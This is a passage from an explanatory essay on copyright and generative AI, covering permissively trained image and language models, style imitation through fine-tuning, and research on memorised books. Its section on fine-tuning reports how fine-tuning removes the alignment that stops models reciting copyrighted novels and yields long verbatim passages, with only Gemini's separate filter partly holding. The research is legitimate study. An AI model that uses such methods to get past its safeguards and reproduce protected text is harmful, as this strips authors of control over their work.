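CommonCanvas, a family of image models trained on Creative Commons pictures, is a more direct test of permissive data. For *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2024) collected about 70 million pictures from Flickr under licences that allow adaptation. The licences for about 25 million of these also allow commercial use. When people compared pictures from the smaller CommonCanvas models with ones from Stable Diffusion 2, they preferred CommonCanvas 37% to 38% of the time. The researchers found no significant difference for the largest model.

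CommonCanvas was trained on clean data but could still produce close likenesses of Elsa and Indiana Jones. It didn't draw Elsa when the prompt named her, and a prompt for "the lion king" didn't produce Disney's characters. But its developers also tried prompts that hinted at characters without naming them, including the "ice princess" and archaeologist prompts that Lee and colleagues had used, and prompts like these could produce the likenesses. Even then, CommonCanvas generally strayed further from the characters than Stable Diffusion 2 did.

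The captions may explain why a hint worked better than a name. The developers had generated them with another model, BLIP-2, which tended to describe a picture without naming who was in it. For a picture of Snoopy, it produced "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears". A model trained on that caption can learn what Snoopy looks like without connecting him to his name, so it may still be able to draw him even if the prompt "Snoopy" fails.

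Elsa was also an easy test to pass, because few of the Flickr pictures could have shown her. The collection was about ten years old when the developers used it, and *Frozen* only came out in November 2013.

Older characters give a different result. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) prompted CommonCanvas-XL-C, a large version trained on the commercially usable pictures, with famous characters' names. Without any fine-tuning, it produced recognisable versions of SpongeBob, Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man. SpongeBob had his yellow skin, two front teeth, white shirt and tie. Such details matter legally because, as *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) explains, courts often define a character by its combination of distinctive features. For example, the original Mickey Mouse,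 who is now in the public domain, didn't wear white gloves.

Alkhatib and colleagues published two pictures of each character, with settings that varied between pictures, and gave no success rate. The pictures show that the model can draw these characters, but not how often an ordinary prompt would produce them.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) suggests that people's own photographs, for example from visits to Disney World, are a likely source of the Mickey Mouse images. A visitor who photographs someone in a Mickey Mouse costume can put the photograph under an open licence, but can't give away Disney's rights in the character. A model can therefore learn to draw characters without their owners' permission even if every photograph in its training data has a valid licence.

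The names could also have reached CommonCanvas through two models its developers relied on. Its text encoder, OpenCLIP, was trained on pictures and captions scraped from the web, and BLIP-2 was also trained on scraped pictures. Either could have helped CommonCanvas connect "SpongeBob" with a yellow, square cartoon figure, even though the part that generates images was trained only on openly licensed pictures. An experiment with a text encoder like BERT and captions written by people would distinguish between these explanations.

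So permissive pretraining can fail for famous characters even without fine-tuning. An obscure character, or one created after the photographs were taken, is more like Elsa, and someone who wanted it would probably have to supply examples. Gokaslan and colleagues expect CommonCanvas to improve in its weak areas, including faces and paintings, if users give it specialised datasets.

Other open-weight models now offer a similar starting point. F Lite (2025), from the stock-image company Freepik and the model host fal, and FIBO (2025), from Bria, are image models trained on licensed pictures. Stability AI's Stable Audio Open (2024), which makes sound effects and short pieces of music, was trained on openly licensed recordings. Adapting one of the image models to an illustrator's style should be no harder than adapting Blank Canvas, but the same may not be true of music. Ordinary photographs contain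 much of the colour and texture that a painter uses, whereas sound effects and amateur recordings may not contain enough for a model to learn a particular singer's voice.

### Did Stability AI remove Greg Rutkowski?

The difference between what a model can draw and which names it responds to also matters in the best-known dispute over an artist's style. Greg Rutkowski paints fantasy scenes for games. In 2022, Stable Diffusion users found that adding his name to a prompt produced polished fantasy art. In one public collection of more than 10 million images and prompts, his name appeared about 93,000 times, while Michelangelo's and Picasso's each appeared about 2,000 times or fewer. That autumn, he and other artists asked Stability AI, the company behind the model, to remove their work.

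After Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, putting Greg Rutkowski's name in a prompt no longer produced images in his style. Many people concluded that the company had removed his pictures from the training data. Somepalli and colleagues repeated this claim in 2024, citing an earlier report. Their own measurements showed that version 1.4 captured his style and version 2.1 didn't. They suggested that the work of several other artists whose styles had vanished, including Ruan Jia, might have been removed too.

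Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, denied at the time that the company had removed artists' works or blocked their names, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. He said it had replaced OpenAI's CLIP text encoder with OpenCLIP, whose training data contained far fewer artists and celebrities. Fortune (2022) reported that the company had filtered the training data for sexual images, but that the change affecting artists came from how the model encodes text. Willison (2022), a software developer, also attributed the change to the new encoder.

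Mostaque had some reason to say this even if it was false, since many of his users were angry about the supposed removal. But admitting to a removal would have pleased the artists, so he had an incentive either way. His explanation also fits the other evidence. Version 2.1 drew on a larger collection of web pictures that included the one used for the earlier versions, so Rutkowski's work would still have been available unless somebody took it out. There was probably never much of it. A search of 12 million pictures from the earlier collection found only 15 whose captions mentioned him. If the old model learned so little about him from its own training pictures, most of the effect of using his name must have come from CLIP and would have disappeared along with it.

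Somepalli and colleagues' scores can't settle whether Stability AI removed Rutkowski's work or only changed the encoder, because a prompt with his name would score badly in either case. On balance, the evidence favours the changed encoder and gives no good reason to think that the company removed his work. The difference matters for Rutkowski because, if only the encoder changed, the new model may still have learned from his pictures, even though prompting with his name no longer produces his style.

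Mostaque told users who missed the artists that they would "need to fine-tune back in". In 2023, according to Harrison Dupré's *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System*, a user called Lykon did this for Rutkowski's style by publishing a LoRA adapter on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Lykon said the loss of the name was the reason for making it, and called the result imperfect but "close enough". Rutkowski had objected publicly to this use of his work. Lykon offered to take the adapter down if he asked, but as Harrison Dupré points out, that wouldn't stop anyone else from making another.

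Lykon's adapter is weaker evidence than Blank Canvas that a model can learn an unseen style, because Stable Diffusion had already been trained on millions of paintings and illustrations, possibly including some of Rutkowski's. It does show that a change to the base model stopped users from imitating his style for less than a year.

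## What does fine-tuning on books teach a language model?

Fine-tuning a language model on novels can have two effects that are easy to confuse. The model can learn to write in an author's voice, and it can start to reproduce passages it memorised in pretraining, including passages from books that were not in the fine-tuning data. In one study, readers preferred a fine-tuned model's imitations of well-known authors to imitations by trained writers. In another, models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's books reproduced long stretches of books by other people. A base model that was not trained on those other books would have no such text to reproduce, but neither study tested such a model.

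### Imitating a novelist's voice

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compares language models with 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. Their instructions included 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style, and a summary of a real passage by that author. The new passage had to follow the summary.

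Three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) first worked from the same instructions as the human writers, with no extra training. The researchers then chose 30 of the authors, all living, bought their books and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works, except for the passages they had based the test on.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated people recruited online compared pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. To judge quality, readers chose the better-written passage. To judge style, they also saw the author's real passage and chose the imitation closer to it.

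| Readers | Judging | Odds ratio, prompted models | Chose the prompted models | Odds ratio, fine-tuned model | Chose the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained writers | Quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers | Style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers | Quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the model. These ratios make the preference look larger than it is, because each one divides the odds of choosing the model's passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the model 74% of the time, its odds are 0.74/0.26, or about 2.85, and the human writer's are 0.26/0.74, or about 0.35, which gives a ratio of about 8. So trained readers chose the fine-tuned model roughly three times in four, not eight times as often as the human writer. The percentages for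 the prompted models were calculated from their odds ratios by reversing these steps.

Only the trained readers reversed their preference. On both questions, they preferred the human writers to the prompted models but preferred the fine-tuned model to the human writers. General readers already liked the prompted models' writing better than the human writers' and had no clear preference on style. They also hardly agreed with one another, scoring between 0.08 and 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, while the trained readers scored between 0.41 and 0.67. The trained readers' judgments are therefore better evidence of whether a model captured a voice, though the general readers are probably more like the people who buy novels.

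The human passages were also imitations. Readers thought the fine-tuned model imitated Atwood better than a writing student did, but the study doesn't show that they preferred the model's writing to Atwood's own.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes the same reversal. Experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and the model's writing in 62% of cases afterwards. In interviews, the writers said the result had shaken their confidence in their own taste. The paper also has 28 writers and 50 authors and appears to draw on the same experiment, so it isn't an independent replication. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon also cite a New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred text written by AI. That fits the general readers' results, but we can't tell from a single overall figure what fine-tuning added.

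### What changed after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning improved the writing partly by removing patterns typical of chatbots. Pangram, an AI-writing detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained readers tended to reject the prompted passages that Pangram rated as most machine-like, and clichés explained about 16% of this association. The association largely disappeared after fine-tuning.

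The experiment can't separate how much the model gained by dropping these habits from how much it gained by learning a particular author's voice. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on one novelist and asking it to imitate another could have helped separate the two. GPT-4o's pretraining data also very probably included many of these books, so fine-tuning may only have made it more likely to use voices it had already learned. Blank Canvas, the image model trained only on photographs, had to learn painting styles from the examples.

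Across 30 authors, including Tony Tulathimutte with two books and Murakami with 22, the researchers found almost no correlation between the amount of text and the gain from fine-tuning. This evidence is limited because each fine-tuned model contributed only one passage, so an author's score depends heavily on how that passage turned out. The researchers also trained three times on most authors' books but only once on those of Murakami, Atwood, Kazuo Ishiguro and Salman Rushdie, which narrowed the differences in the amount of training. Still, 29 of the 30 models beat the human writers on style, so having only a few books can't have hindered fine-tuning much, and a new novelist with two books has little protection from being imitated.

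Fine-tuning a model on an author's books and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The writers in the study would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. This assumes $25 per million training tokens and $3 for generating the text, so $81 covers about 3 million training tokens. The same amount of training costs $16.83 on Inkling, so most of the $81 is due to OpenAI's prices. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison with $25,000 leaves out the work of turning short passages into a novel. They judged that models at the time couldn't sustain a plot over thousands of words.

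Before readers saw the fine-tuned model's passages, the researchers regenerated any that repeated the author's own words or left out required content, then had GPT-4o correct grammar and inconsistencies. This may have improved the model's results on quality, but it seems unlikely to explain the large change on style.

The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-4o, which doesn't have open weights. They had tried the open-weight Llama 3.1 but found it poor at following their long instructions. Open-weight models are now much more capable, so the result probably applies to them too, but there is little direct evidence. *TINY_SCHILLER* (2026) describes adapting a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to German drama and then to one character, using 127 examples. The second step took three minutes on a consumer graphics card. This shows that the procedure is easy on open weights, but it doesn't show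 that a reader would find the character convincing.

### How much of a book a model can hold

Chakrabarty and colleagues had to regenerate some passages, which points to the other effect of fine-tuning, the release of memorised text. The amount of text that can be released depends on the base model and the book.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorisation in 14 open-weight models without fine-tuning them. They used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for pretraining. They moved through each book in small steps, each time giving the model a short piece of the text and calculating the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50 tokens.

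That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, so it falls quickly as the piece gets longer. If a model gave every correct token a 90% chance, it would reproduce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). Cooper and colleagues counted a piece as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%.

Most models had memorised little of most books, but there were large exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorised only about 0.6% of the pieces sampled from across Books3, but nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. For 43% of the Harry Potter text, it would produce the exact continuation at least half the time, and the researchers got it to generate an almost perfect copy of the book. Books3 also includes *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta, but the researchers could extract less than 0.4% of it from any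 of the models. Because memorisation varies so much between books, an average over all of them would be little help in assessing Kadrey's claim or any claim by J. K. Rowling.

A model doesn't necessarily memorise the books it trains on. Pythia 12B was also trained on Books3, but it yielded less than half a percent of Harry Potter, even when the researchers counted every passage the model had at least a 1% chance of generating. At that threshold, Llama 3.1 70B yielded 91%.

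Two checks make it very unlikely that the models reproduced text word for word just by being good at writing English prose. Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose developers didn't train it on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce only four short passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama. The researchers also tested Llama models on books published after the models' training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

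### Fine-tuning on one author releases others

Most people use versions of these models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests, a process called alignment. Aligned models seldom recite books when asked. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning undoes this, using 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full passages, a task a legitimate writing assistant might do. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 has open weights.

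The researchers then gave each model summaries of books it hadn't seen in fine-tuning. For 30 of these books, the models had been fine-tuned on other books by the same author. For the remaining 51, by 32 authors, they had been fine-tuned only on Murakami's books.

Liu and colleagues measured how much of a book a model reproduced by looking for runs of at least five consecutive words that its output shared with the book. They discarded matches with wording already in the summary and combined the results of many attempts. They then calculated coverage, the share of the book's words that fell inside a matching run.

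The aligned GPT-4o averaged 7.4%, and its longest run was 26 words. After fine-tuning, the three models averaged 35% on books by the author they had trained on and 49% on books by other authors, where DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged about 47%.

Coverage was higher after training on Murakami than after training on the test books' own author, probably because the two tests used different books. The Murakami test used many bestsellers by other writers, and coverage rose strongly with a book's popularity on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test with five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors, coverage stayed within about 3% of the Murakami result.

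The 49% average overstates how much of each book a user could read, because short phrases match by chance. Text that a fine-tuned model generated for one book covered 11% of an unrelated book on average, which is a better baseline than the 7% for the aligned GPT-4o. More than three quarters of the covered words in the unfamiliar authors' books were in runs of five to nine words. Only 5.6% were in runs of more than 50 words, or just under 3% of the average book.

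The averages don't show the very large differences between books. The table gives results for six books, using models fine-tuned only on Murakami. "Longest run" means the longest stretch of a book that a model copied in a single answer.

| Book | Aligned GPT-4o, coverage | Fine-tuned GPT-4o, coverage | Longest run | Fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, coverage | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Human Acts* (Han Kang) | 6% | 25% | 15 words | 26% | 15 words |
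| *The Love Hypothesis* (Ali Hazelwood) | 5% | 43% | 17 words | 38% | 16 words |
| *Kindred* (Octavia Butler) | 4% | 51% | 97 words | 51% | 55 words |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* (Margaret Atwood) | 6% | 72% | 425 words | 51% | 244 words |
| *Coraline* (Neil Gaiman) | 8% | 92% | 394 words | 63% | 128 words |
| *A Game of Thrones* (George R. R. Martin) | 11% | 69% | 444 words | 72% | 452 words |

The 43% coverage of *The Love Hypothesis* is probably mostly phrases found in many romance novels. DeepSeek, an open-weight model, copied a passage from *A Game of Thrones* longer than a typical paperback page without a mistake. GPT-4o reproduced more than two thirds of *Coraline* in runs of over 50 words.

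Fine-tuning didn't remove every safeguard. Google filters Gemini's outputs separately from the model, so Gemini sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice naming the book it would have recited. DeepSeek's open weights come with no such filter.

People who only want a style may get the author's text by accident. Among copied runs longer than 20 words, 40% from GPT-4o and 14% from DeepSeek came from a different part of the book than the one summarised. Chakrabarty and colleagues had the original passages and checked for copying before showing anything to readers. A hobbyist who has fine-tuned a model on a favourite novelist may not check, and may not recognise a paragraph by somebody else.

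### Why Virginia Woolf worked as well as Murakami

Fine-tuning can lead a model to reproduce copyrighted text even when the fine-tuning data contains none. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels and, separately, on short stories generated by a language model, then tested both versions on *The Handmaid's Tale*. The models trained on Woolf reproduced about as much of Atwood's novel as those trained on Murakami. Training on the generated stories raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long runs of the novel's text, even though the researchers used as many training examples as they had with Murakami.

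The researchers conclude that overlap with the pretraining data explains the different results. Woolf's novels are widely available online and were almost certainly in that data, so fine-tuning on them may reactivate what the model stored during pretraining. The generated stories weren't in the data, so the model had no stored copy of them to reactivate.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one test book. Besides being in the pretraining data, Woolf's prose is also much more similar to *The Handmaid's Tale* than simple machine-written stories are. Recently written, unpublished novels would be a better comparison, because they are literary prose that no model has seen. If fine-tuning on them also made a model reproduce Atwood's text, overlap with the pretraining data couldn't be the explanation.

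Whichever explanation is right, the finding means that inspecting fine-tuning data can miss infringement. A dataset made up entirely of Virginia Woolf's writing would pass inspection, but the resulting model could still reproduce text from Margaret Atwood's books.

A further test used Llama 3.1 405B, whose developer published both the base model and the aligned version. The base model reached 92% coverage and produced runs of up to 2,680 words. Coverage fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% in the aligned version, depending on the book. Fine-tuning the aligned version on Murakami raised coverage to between 50% and 80%, so alignment had mostly hidden the text without removing it.

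Getting memorised text out of an open model doesn't always require fine-tuning. If the developer has published the base model, people can use that instead, as Cooper and colleagues did. Fine-tuning adds the most when only an aligned version is available.

### What a base without the books would change

A model can reproduce only what it has memorized, so pretraining only on permissively licensed data removes this risk for books absent from that data. Fine-tuning such a model on Murakami or Woolf couldn't make it reproduce *The Handmaid's Tale*. Phi 4 is the closest thing to a test of this, but Cooper and colleagues didn't fine-tune it, and its developers didn't use only permissively licensed data.

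Removing pirated books alone would not be enough. Liu and colleagues found that 80 of their 81 test books were in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirate collection. They also searched two large collections of web pages for the longest copied passages. An average of 61% per book had no exact match, but that fell to 26% when they ignored punctuation and capitalization. Much of the text was therefore also on the web, where a developer could collect it without downloading a book. A dataset of openly licensed text should exclude most of those pages, though some openly licensed pages will still quote from novels.

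A fine-tuner could put a book into a clean model by training on it. By the earlier estimate, even a LoRA adapter can store far more than one novelist's collected works. But the fine-tuner would need a copy of every book the model was to reproduce, whereas a model like Llama 3.1 70B has already memorized some books. Whether weights that hold a book legally count as a copy is a separate question.

Permissive pretraining offers much less protection against imitation of a voice, because the fine-tuner can supply the author's books. How well this would work on a permissively pretrained model is uncertain. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, gives some reason for doubt. Fine-tuning on period writing significantly improved the open-weight Qwen 2.5 7B at judging which answers were likely in historical texts, but talkie, a model pretrained on such writing,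 scored best in every category. Talkie is nearly twice as large, which may account for some of its lead. If the rest comes from pretraining, a model pretrained on little modern fiction may need fine-tuning on more than a few novels to sound like a living author.

The models needed for a proper test already exist. The Comma models from *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) were trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several models trained only on old writing, with cut-off dates from 1875 to 1930. The most useful for this test is probably talkie. According to *talkie 13b*, a page from its developers, talkie-lm, the base model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, so its training data contains nothing by Atwood. The developers also published a modern counterpart with the same architecture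 and amount of training computation.

Researchers could fine-tune both models on half of a living novelist's books and measure how much of the other half each one reproduces. The modern model might reproduce some of it, but talkie should match it only by chance. Researchers could then show readers both models' imitations alongside the author's own passages, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did. If readers found talkie's imitations nearly as close as the modern model's, leaving modern books out of pretraining would do little to protect a novelist's voice. If they found talkie's much worse, a few dollars of fine-tuning would not make up for the missing books.

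## What can a cheap fine-tune not supply?

A cheap fine-tune can't supply broad knowledge or general ability. Someone who fine-tunes a weak language model on a few novels gets a weak model with a new style. This limits the argument from cheap fine-tuning, because language models trained only on permissive data are well behind the best open-weight models. Even fine-tuning on 190,000 books, which costs one or two thousand dollars in computing, would probably leave most of that gap.

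### How good permissively trained models are

The two Comma models were trained on the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. The text includes research papers, patents, court decisions, Wikipedia, computer code and books published before 1929. The developers spent two years on the collection, according to their announcement of *The Common Pile v0.1*. Filtering reduced the text to 1.8 terabytes, or about 460 billion tokens at the developers' rate of four bytes per token.

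Both models have 7 billion parameters. One processed 1 trillion tokens in training and the other 2 trillion. The table uses results from *The Common Pile v0.1* to compare the 2-trillion-token model with three models trained on unlicensed text. MMLU tests knowledge of school and university subjects, and HellaSwag tests the ability to pick the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. HumanEval tests the ability to write short programs, with ten attempts at each.

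| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 2 trillion | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 71.3 |

With the same amount of training, Comma did slightly better than Llama 2 overall and much better at programming. It did worse on everyday scenes, probably because the Common Pile contains few personal blogs, tutorials or pages about hobbies and sport.

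Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers have since become better at filtering web text. *open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2025) offers a fairer comparison of the data itself, training the same 1.7-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model's average score was 0.57 with FineWeb-Edu, a filtered web collection, 0.50 with Comma's data, and 0.47 with the English part of Common Corpus, another permissive collection. The 0.07 difference between FineWeb-Edu and Comma's data is substantial, since more than tripling the FineWeb-Edu training to 1 trillion tokens added only 0.03. KL3M, a permissive dataset of almost entirely government documents, did worst in a smaller comparison by Comma's developers.

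Comma was also trained on far less text than Qwen3 8B, about 2 trillion tokens compared with 36 trillion. Its developers couldn't simply train for longer, because their run already repeated some sources up to 16 times. The supply of openly licensed text is growing. About half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, and *The German Commons* (2025) adds 154 billion tokens of German text. But even together, these collections are a small fraction of the size of Qwen3 8B's training data.

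The best open-weight models now perform much better than small models like these. The much larger Kimi K3 scored 94.4 on *Chronologic*'s knowledge questions about the past, whereas Qwen 2.5 7B scored 25.5.

Apertus, a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, is often suggested as a lawful alternative. According to *Apertus* (2025), its developers used web pages whose owners hadn't opted out through robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. They also applied the opt-outs of January 2025 to older copies of the web. heise online's *Apertus tested* lists versions of FineWeb among the main sources. The developers respected owners' objections, but most of the pages carry no open licence.

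The looser rule gave Apertus 15 trillion tokens, but Ibrahim (2026), in *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that the original 70-billion-parameter version is well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, attributes part of the disadvantage of openness to data that developers of such models can't use. Money and computing power also matter, so the Apertus results don't show how much of the gap comes from the data rule.

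### What it takes to raise general ability

A general improvement to a model can take trillions of tokens of further training. In July 2026, the Apertus team released version 1.5, which it made by continuing to pretrain the first version. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* reports that the 8-billion-parameter model received 4 trillion more tokens and the 70-billion-parameter model 2 trillion. By the 6ND rule, the smaller model's extra training comes to about 133,000 H100 hours, or $270,000 to $530,000 at $2 to $4 an hour. By comparison, fine-tuning a model of the same size on three passes over one novelist's books cost $1.32.

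A small fine-tune changes how a model uses what it has already learned. A few novels are enough to shift its vocabulary, sentence length and usual subjects, because these appear on every page. General ability depends on facts and methods from thousands of fields, most of which never come up in the novels. Fine-tuning Comma on the novels would do little to improve its chemistry or debugging.

Larger runs can add more, but they can also damage what the model knew before. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) measured this damage after continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of computer code. On tests of earlier abilities, a fully fine-tuned model scored 0.545 and one with a rank-256 LoRA adapter scored 0.617. After training on mathematical web pages, which are largely ordinary English sentences, the two models scored almost the same (0.613 and 0.616). Training on English novels would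 therefore probably do less damage than training on code.

The adapter forgets less partly because it changes the model less, which also limits what it can learn. Thinking Machines found that when a dataset exceeds the adapter's capacity, the adapter keeps improving but learns less from each training step. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) penalised changes to the weights that mattered most to old knowledge, in order to protect it. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting but made the model learn the new material more slowly or less well.

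### One pass over 190,000 books

Suppose someone has 190,000 books, nearly as many as in Books3, and trains a 7-billion-parameter model on each of them once. At 100,000 tokens per book, that makes 19 billion tokens. The assumed length is realistic, since the 124,898 pre-1929 books in Comma's training data average about 93,000 tokens each. The 6ND rule gives:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ operations

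An H100 doing 400 trillion useful operations per second would need about 550 hours. Full fine-tuning of this model doesn't fit in one H100's memory without special measures, so the run might use eight H100s for three days. Either way, it would cost $1,100 to $2,200.

Training would cost more if the GPUs reached less than the 40% of their advertised peak assumed here. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a model with 774 million parameters trained from scratch on 26.5 billion tokens of books. Training took 90 hours on eight A100s, at an estimated cost of $1,440. If that was a single pass over the data, the GPUs reached only about 15% of their advertised peak. At 15%, training on the 190,000 books would take about 1,500 H100 hours and cost $3,000 to $6,000, which a determined hobbyist could still afford.

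The model couldn't store all this text word for word. The books contain 19 billion bits at the earlier estimate of 1 bit per token, while the whole model could hold 14 billion at the estimated 2 bits per parameter, even if it stored nothing else. A rank-256 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 700 million parameters, enough for 1.4 billion bits, or about 14,000 of the books. These are upper limits, and one training pass would probably store far less, just as Pythia 12B retained little of Harry Potter.

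Learning general patterns takes less capacity than memorising text, so the run should still teach the model a good deal about prose. The books would contain thousands of examples of how novelists handle dialogue or how historians introduce a source. The model would also learn facts that many of the books repeat, but a fact that appears only once would probably have little effect on it.

Models trained almost entirely on old books give some idea of what books alone contribute. TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913*, has 7.24 billion parameters and processed 140 billion tokens, seven times as many as in this example. It answered 43.3% of a set of easy school science questions correctly. GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019 trained on web pages, scored 50.8%, and Qwen3-4B scored 77.4%. GPT-1914, another of these models, reproduced period style better than a modern chatbot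 but wrote less coherently.

Old books are a harsh test because they lack modern science and their scanned text is full of errors. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) measured both problems. Its pre-1931 model, talkie, knew less than its web-trained counterpart, but leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. In a separate experiment, training on raw machine-read scans was only 30% as efficient as training on the same texts transcribed by people, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Someone with modern e-books would avoid most of these problems. But talkie also had great difficulty with programming. Given examples, it and smaller models like it could solve only problems that needed one simple line or a small change to an example. Modern novels and biographies would not help much with this, because they also contain almost no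 code.

A fine-tuner who wants the model to remember more can train on the books again, at a cost of $1,100 to $2,200 per extra pass. Another option is synthetic continued pretraining, in which a second model rewrites the material as summaries, questions and answers, or discussions. Training on each fact in many forms makes the model more likely to be able to use that fact later. This is practical for one specialist library. For 190,000 books, ten versions of everything would come to 190 billion tokens, and generating them could cost more than the training.

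A fine-tuner's main obstacle therefore depends on the goal. For one author's style, neither compute nor data is much of an obstacle. For a large library, compute is still cheap, and the harder problem is that a model retains little from a single pass. Buying the books would also cost far more than training on them. At an assumed $10 each, 190,000 books would cost $1.9 million, so the low price of training mainly helps people who already have the books or are willing to pirate them. For general ability, the main limit is the amount and variety of data, and compute also becomes expensive because the model must process trillions of tokens.

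The weakness of permissive models such as Comma gives authors only limited protection, because someone who wants both a capable model and a novelist's voice can start from Qwen or Kimi instead. Their weights are just as easy to download.

### Learning from another model's output

Developers of permissive models can make up for the shortage of text by training on text generated by other models. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) combines openly licensed text and government documents with synthetic exercises in mathematics, programming and following instructions. In Nezhurina and colleagues' comparison, this dataset scored 0.56, almost as high as FineWeb-Edu's 0.57.

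Most of the catching up came from two tests that favour models trained on exercise-like text. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu led 0.64 to 0.59. The gain in mathematics was much larger. A model trained on MixtureVitae solved 53% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, while the same model trained on Comma's data solved 6%. In a smaller run, removing the instruction and mathematics data cut the score from 47% to 3%. MixtureVitae includes GSM8K's own practice questions, so the model had trained on similar problems, but the result held when Nguyen and colleagues removed test questions that overlapped with the training data. Targeted data can therefore raise one ability sharply without closing the general gap.

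Nguyen and colleagues call their approach "permissive-first". They accept synthetic text only if the model that wrote it has a permissive licence and its source material was permissively licensed or in the public domain. But a permissive licence on a model covers the use of its weights, and doesn't mean that the developer had permission to use the works it was trained on. The Common Pile excludes text written by language models because its developers think it is unsettled whether anyone can put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed works.

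Synthetic data can also come with restrictions. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which documents a Tamil language model trained from scratch, cites a tool for reading scanned pages whose licence treats any model trained substantially on its output as a derivative of the tool. A second tool's terms restrict training on its output without written permission. Agaram's developers also used a Tamil translation of Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. The translation carried an open software licence, although the original allows only non-commercial use. The developers maintain that a model trained on a dataset isn't a copy or adaptation of it, but acknowledge that the law hasn't settled this.

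Even developers who try to avoid other models' text have trouble keeping it out. Agaram's developers banned replies written by leading commercial models from the training data, but an audit found such text in two places. Levine and colleagues trained talkie on old text to keep modern influence out, then used Anthropic's Claude to grade its answers and hold practice conversations with it. After the grading stage, an earlier version tended to answer in lists. TypewriterLM's developers were stricter. They let Claude write some of the questions but took the answers from documents published before 1914, allowing only words from the source passage and a short list of function words.

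Synthetic data can give a model skills that depend on copyrighted works while exposing it to very little of their text. For example, a model that learns arithmetic from synthetic exercises has little opportunity to memorise a novel, unless the model that wrote the exercises copied passages into them. The developer could truthfully say that the dataset contained no unlicensed books, but it would be misleading to say that the model did not depend on such books. The second claim matters most to authors who object to unpaid use of their work.

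## Who is liable when an open model is fine-tuned on copyrighted works?

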